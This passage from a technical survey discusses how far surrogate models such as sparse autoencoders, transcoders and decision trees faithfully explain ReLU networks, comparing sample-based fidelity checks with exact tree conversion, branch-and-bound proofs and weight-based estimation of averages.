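In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are surrogates for a single layer of a network. They rebuild the layer's activity from a small number of features that people can try to interpret. Lim and colleagues gradually rotated and rescaled the input distribution of a small ReLU network with 256 hidden neurons. The surrogate's reconstruction error rose steadily with the size of the change.

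Lim and colleagues then tested surrogates of language models on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts meant to provoke false statements. Their main comparisons cover only the unfamiliar text, so they don't measure how much fidelity the surrogates had lost. But they could repair each surrogate by realigning it using about 2,000 recordings of the layer's activity on the new text. For GPT-2 Small on the prompts, replacing the layer's activity with the transcoder's version changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047 before the repair and by 0.001 after it. The repair took half a second, but it needed samples of the new text and access to the network's internal activity.

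Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked in *Surrogate Fidelity* whether language models with public weights can stand in for models that people can only query. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much this preference changed.

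The median R² between pairs of models was 0.72 for their answers to the original questions, but 0.45 for the changes in their answers caused by deleting sentences. So models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. For a small Llama model and GPT-4o, R² was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split into two groups by correct answer.

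### Three claims of global fidelity

When a paper calls a surrogate or a score "global", it helps to ask which inputs the evidence comes from, how many there were, and what conclusions they can support.

Eshbaugh fits a linear formula to a network's outputs and uses its R² as a "single, global measure" of how close to linear the network is. On the California house-price data, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of incomes, about 16,500 records, and also tested the formula on the lowest and highest tenths, about 2,060 records each. R² was about 0.65 in the middle and at the top, but 0.29 at the bottom. The evidence therefore supports a separate claim about each income group in this dataset, since a single R² for the network would obscure the difference. None of the three values bounds the error on an unusual combination of inputs.

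*ReasonX* (2026), a tool for asking questions about a model's decisions, includes a recipe for a "global surrogate". The recipe trains a network on a dataset, uses the network to label the same dataset, and fits a decision tree of depth 3 to those labels. It doesn't test the tree on new inputs, so it can show only how well the tree reproduces the network's labels on that dataset. If the user then drew 3,000 new records from the distribution that produced the dataset and found no disagreement, they could add that the tree disagrees with the network on fewer than 0.1% of such records. "Global" here means that the user fits the tree to the whole dataset, not that the tree matches the network everywhere.

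The third example, *ExplainReduce* (2025), builds "global explanations" by selecting a few formulas from a large set of local ones. It defines fidelity as the average loss over n data points, so a lower value is better. What this average can establish depends on the loss:

- For classification, the loss always lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 2,000 fresh data points and an average loss of 0.05, it shows with 95% confidence that the true average is below 0.08 on the distribution that supplied them. A sharper form of the inequality, which takes account of how low the measured average is, brings this down to about 0.063.
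- For regression, the loss is the squared error, which has no upper limit. Without a known limit on the errors, the average describes only the n points tested.

The definition also covers the full set of local formulas, one for each point. The score then checks each formula at the point it was made for, so the points are not fresh. A second score applies each formula to neighbouring data points, which checks it slightly farther from its own point, but still only where there are data.

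### When is fidelity on expected inputs enough?

Many users will reply that they don't need a surrogate that matches the network everywhere. A bank wants to understand decisions about its applicants, so it doesn't matter to the bank whether the surrogate is right about an applicant aged 400. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation accordingly, as a simpler model that should correctly answer the questions people care about, weighted by a stated distribution. Requiring a small error on every input would also rule out most surrogates that people could test, because no choice of queries can guarantee this for ReLU networks in general.

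Agreement on a sample is a good defence of a surrogate if the sample is fresh and drawn at random from the inputs the surrogate will face, and if rare errors are tolerable. Random noise is not an adequate substitute for such a sample, because even a surrogate that always gives the same output can score well on it. Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on the number of decisions, since a disagreement rate of 0.03% still allows 3,000 wrong explanations among 10 million decisions.

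The errors may also be concentrated in a small group. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, an overall rate below 0.03% guarantees only that the rate within the group is below 3%, since all the disagreements could be there. To guarantee 0.03% for that group, the bank would need 10,000 queries from the group with no disagreements. Such differences are easy to miss in an overall score, which is why *Context-Adaptive Inference* advises flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

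The defence is weaker when people use a surrogate to answer "what if" questions. An applicant might ask what would have happened with a higher income and the same job, and that combination may be rare in the bank's data. The results of Chlenski and colleagues suggest that agreement on real inputs is a poor guide to agreement on the effect of changing them. A bank that uses a surrogate to answer such questions should also test it on altered applications.

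The guarantee from agreement on a sample fails when someone else chooses the inputs. An applicant who finds one case that the surrogate gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, so the disagreement rate on that person's applications could be 100%, however rare such cases are among ordinary ones. The guarantee also fails if the surrogate is meant to find rare or hidden behaviour in the network, because a test on typical inputs is unlikely to include those that trigger it.

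Gradual change is easier to handle because the bank can test the surrogate every month on 10,000 randomly chosen recent applications, as long as it can still run the network. Each test would cost about $1 at the price assumed earlier.

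## What can be established by reading the weights instead of sampling?

Someone who has a network's weights can prove things about inputs that nobody has tested. For example, the neuron described earlier outputs zero throughout the box of 784-pixel images except near one corner. Queries inside the box are very unlikely to find that corner, but the signs of the neuron's 784 weights are enough to identify it. Each weight is positive if its pixel equals 1 at the corner and negative if it equals 0.

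A whole network is harder to read than a single neuron. One can rewrite the network as a decision tree, prove a bound on its output over many inputs at once, or estimate its average output.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to turn a network into a tree that computes exactly the same function. Each internal node tests whether one neuron's weighted sum is positive. Once we know the results for one layer, the sums in the next layer are affine functions of the original inputs, so we can write the next tests in terms of those inputs. Each leaf holds the affine formula for its activation pattern. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) had already given such an algorithm for ReLU classifiers.

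For the network with the ring-shaped boundary, the tree asks four questions:

1. Is x₁ > 1? (neuron 1)
2. Is x₂ > 1? (neuron 2)
3. Is x₁ + x₂ < −1? (neuron 3)
4. Is neuron 4's sum positive? The formula for this sum depends on the earlier answers. After yes, yes and no, the question is whether x₁ + x₂ > 3.

For the input (1.5, 2) the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. The leaf's formula is x₁ + x₂ − 3, which gives 0.5. The network computes 0.5 + 1 + 0 − 1, which is also 0.5.

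A tree of four yes-or-no questions has 16 leaves, but no input can reach three of them. No input satisfies the first three conditions together, which rules out two leaves. If the first three answers are all no, neuron 4's sum is −1, which rules out a third. The other 13 leaves are the network's activation regions.

This tree can combine several inputs in one test, whereas the surrogate trees discussed earlier test one input at a time. It therefore needs only one test to represent the diagonal border of max(0, x₁ − x₂).

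### How large the trees get

A ReLU network with N hidden neurons produces a tree with up to 2^N leaves. Aytekin trained a small network to compute x² from 5,000 values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden neurons with a variant of ReLU that also has two linear pieces, so the tree starts with 16 leaves. Removing the impossible ones leaves five:

| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
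| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

With these five formulas, anyone can work out by hand that the network's largest error on the whole interval is about 0.4, at x = 2.5. The formulas also give the network's output outside the training range. At x = 10, it is about 32 instead of 100.

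Aytekin acknowledges that 64 neurons in the first layer already produce at least 2^64 branches, but suggests that many are impossible and can be removed. Removing them works well for a network with one input, but not well enough for the digit classifier with three layers of 64 neurons, whose tree would still have a leaf for each of its 2^64 or more activation regions.

The network is much smaller than its tree because it stores each neuron's test once, while the tree must repeat the test in every branch. Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks* starts from the tree and shows that M neurons are enough to represent one with 2^M leaves, if the tree's tests may combine inputs.

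Nguyen and colleagues converted networks with two hidden layers of five neurons into decision trees, which could have up to 1,024 leaves. After they removed contradictory rules and then pruned the trees, the trees averaged about 10 rules for a thyroid dataset and 46 for a banknote dataset. On an artificial problem with two inputs and a curved class boundary, the converted trees averaged 13 rules and always agreed with the network on the test data. Ordinary trees fitted to the same networks averaged 39 leaves and agreed 97.5% of the time. On HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, ordinary trees agreed with the networks 85% of the time.

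The pruned trees agreed with the network on 100% of the test records, but this does not prove that they agree on every input. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the pruned trees averaged 11 rules. With generic weights, the five first-layer neurons alone produce at least 32 regions, so the pruning must have merged or dropped some.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) makes larger conversions possible by building only the branches that the training and test data reach. From their measurements, Monke and colleagues extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. Nguyen and colleagues' method would take more than 10^49 years. But the smaller tree has no path for a new input whose activation pattern never occurred in the data, so someone must add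 one from the original network. Monke and colleagues note that removing only the impossible branches would keep the tree exact for every input, but would take much more time and memory.

Even a tree of manageable size may be unreadable, because each test can involve every input. Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand, so they reduce each one to scores for how much each input contributes to the output. Their "global" score averages over the regions that the data reach, giving each region equal weight regardless of how many records it holds.

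A tree can sometimes be shortened without losing exactness. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts networks that choose an action by picking the largest of several outputs. In its example, one branch reaches a point where only the first output can be the largest, so further tests could not change the choice.

### Proving a bound over a whole box

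Many claims can be proved without finding the formula in every region. Suppose we want to show that the network with the ring outputs zero everywhere in the square where x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1.4. Branch and bound calculates an upper limit on the output over the whole square and splits the square only if that limit is too high.

1. In the full square, neurons 1 and 2 output at most 0.4 each and neuron 3 outputs at most 1. Neuron 4's sum is therefore at most 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. This doesn't prove that neuron 4 stays off, because the calculation assumes that the other three neurons can peak at the same input.
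2. Split the square at x₁ = 0. In the right half, neuron 3 outputs zero, so neuron 4's sum is at most −0.2. The output is zero throughout that half.
3. In the left half, neuron 1 is off, but the limit is still 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 0.4. Split this half at x₂ = 0. In the lower part, neuron 2 is off too, and the limit is 1 − 1 = 0. In the upper part, neuron 3 outputs zero and the limit is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.

The proof needs three boxes and no queries, and it covers every point of five activation regions.

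A program that does this usually also runs the network on inputs from the unsettled boxes, in case one disproves the claim. If it runs out of time before settling the claim, the true maximum still lies between the largest value it has found and the highest upper bound among the remaining boxes.

Adding up separate limits, as in this example, soon becomes too crude in deeper networks. Huchette and colleagues survey how linear programming and mixed-integer programming can do better. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, so that the neuron may be on or off. One can replace its output y = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

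y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A linear program then finds the largest network output that these inequalities allow. This is a valid upper bound, but it may be too high. For example, if a neuron's input z ranges from −2 to 2, the inequalities allow its output y to be 1 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Treating the neuron's on and off cases separately removes this error. Mixed-integer programming does this with a variable that must be 0 or 1.

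For images, splitting on neurons makes more sense than splitting on inputs, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2^784 boxes.

### Checking a surrogate everywhere in a domain

Applying the same method to the difference between a network and its surrogate can establish uniform fidelity. An ordinary tree is a convenient surrogate because each leaf covers a box of inputs and has a simple formula.

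One surrogate for the network with the ring is a tree that outputs 0 when x₁ ≤ 2 and x₁ − 2 otherwise. Neuron 3 is off throughout the domain 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.5.

- In the leaf where x₁ ≤ 2, neuron 1 outputs at most 1 and neuron 2 at most 0.5. The network's output is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, while the tree outputs 0.
- In the other leaf, neurons 1 and 4 are on throughout. The network outputs x₁ − 2 plus neuron 2's output, and the tree outputs x₁ − 2. The difference is neuron 2's output, which is between 0 and 0.5.

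The tree's output is therefore within 0.5 of the network's at every input in the domain, which agreement on a sample cannot guarantee. No smaller bound holds, because the two outputs differ by 0.5 at (2, 1.5).

Bounding the difference directly can give a tighter result than bounding the two outputs separately. In the second leaf, the network's output lies between 0 and 2.5 and the tree's between 0 and 2. These ranges alone show only that the difference lies between −2 and 2.5. Subtracting the formulas first cancels the shared term x₁ − 2.

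For classifiers, one can bound the difference between each other class's score and the score of the class the tree predicts in each leaf. If all of these differences stay negative throughout a leaf, the network and the tree assign the same label everywhere in it.

### Where proofs become too expensive

No known method of checking from the weights whether a surrogate is exact is fast for every network. The hardness results of Stargalla and colleagues apply here too. Even when the surrogate always outputs zero, checking whether it matches the network exactly can be as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

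Ordinary networks may be easier, but the cost depends heavily on the size of the box. Consider the digit classifier with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons. Assume the usual random starting weights and zero biases, and let every pixel of a typical digit move up or down by a small amount r. (For simplicity, ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values.)

A first-layer neuron's sum can then change by up to r times the total absolute value of its 784 weights, or about 31.6 × r. Before the change, the sums have a standard deviation of about 0.45 across neurons. A neuron is undecided if its sum is close enough to zero for the change to switch it on or off.

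| Change allowed per pixel | Undecided first-layer neurons | Largest possible number of on/off combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 6 of 100 | 64 |
| 0.01 | about 51 of 100 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| 0.1 | practically all | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Trained weights would give different figures, a good bound can settle many combinations at once, and the second layer adds more undecided neurons. Still, this explains why a proof can be practical for a small box around one image but not for the box of all valid images, where nearly every first-layer neuron can switch. To claim that a surrogate matches the network everywhere is to make a claim about that larger box.

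Allowing a larger error makes a proof easier. If the tolerance is large enough, a single crude bound may cover the entire box, but a surrogate that could be wrong by that much may be useless.

### Estimating an average from the weights

Someone who needs only a network's average output doesn't have to examine its regions. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a particular network's average output over standard normal inputs from its weights, without running it on any of those inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network like those discussed here.)

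The method follows the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer. The simplest version records only their means and covariances, which measure how much the values vary and how they vary together. The network in the following example has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and outputs max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1).

1. The inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For such inputs, max(0, x) has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
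2. The sum max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1 therefore has a mean of 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202, and a variance of 2 × 0.341 = 0.682.
3. Treat this sum as normally distributed. The average of its ReLU is then 0.238.

The exact answer is 0.256, so the estimate is about 7% too low. The error comes from step 3, because the sum of two such neurons is skewed rather than normally distributed. A sum over hundreds of neurons is usually much closer to normal, so the method works best for wide networks.

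Wu and colleagues reduce the remaining error by also tracking higher-order cumulants, which describe how a distribution departs from a normal one. Third-order cumulants, for instance, measure lopsidedness. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Each extra order also requires more computation.

For a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, they prove that the method can beat sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, and the main experiments use ReLU. For ReLU networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues compared the method with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations:

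- With two hidden layers, its best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller.
- With four hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 10 to 100.
- With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to order 4.

These comparisons count operations, not time. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

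The advantage is especially useful for rare events. In one test, the final output was 1 if a neuron's sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability that the sum exceeded 3. Using roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a typical error under 30%. A sample of that size would almost always contain no such event.

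The approach can also estimate a surrogate's average fidelity. Without running either network on any input, Wu and colleagues estimated the average mismatch between a random network of width 16 and a smaller one of width 8, and trained the smaller one to reduce it. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than training on samples. They suggest the method may lose accuracy as the smaller network's weights stop being random.

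Trained networks are the most important open case. The guarantees are for random weights, and training creates structure in the weights that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues expect that handling this structure will require information about how training proceeded. They also don't know whether such methods can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the required error is very small. How to handle inputs that come from a dataset instead of a known formula is also an open problem. This matters for surrogates because people usually want the average fidelity on real records or photographs, not on normally distributed noise.

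Even a perfect estimate of the average would not bound the worst error, since a narrow bump hardly changes the average.

### Which claim each method supports

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tree conversion | The same output on every input, if the pruning removed only impossible branches | The network's weights | The tree can double in size with every neuron, and even small trees may be hard to read |
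| Branch and bound | A limit on the surrogate's error everywhere in a stated box, or an input that breaks the limit | The network's weights and the surrogate's formulas | Too many neurons can switch within the box |
| Estimation from weights | An estimated average over a stated distribution | The network's weights and a formula for the input distribution | Wu and colleagues' method did worse than sampling at eight layers with width 256 in its most detailed version, and has no guarantee for trained networks |

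Someone with only query access can't use any of these methods directly. If they have recovered the weights from queries, they can apply all three to the copy, but what they prove about the copy holds for the original only where the two agree. If the recovery missed a neuron that never switched between active and inactive during the queries, a property proved for the copy could be false for the original.
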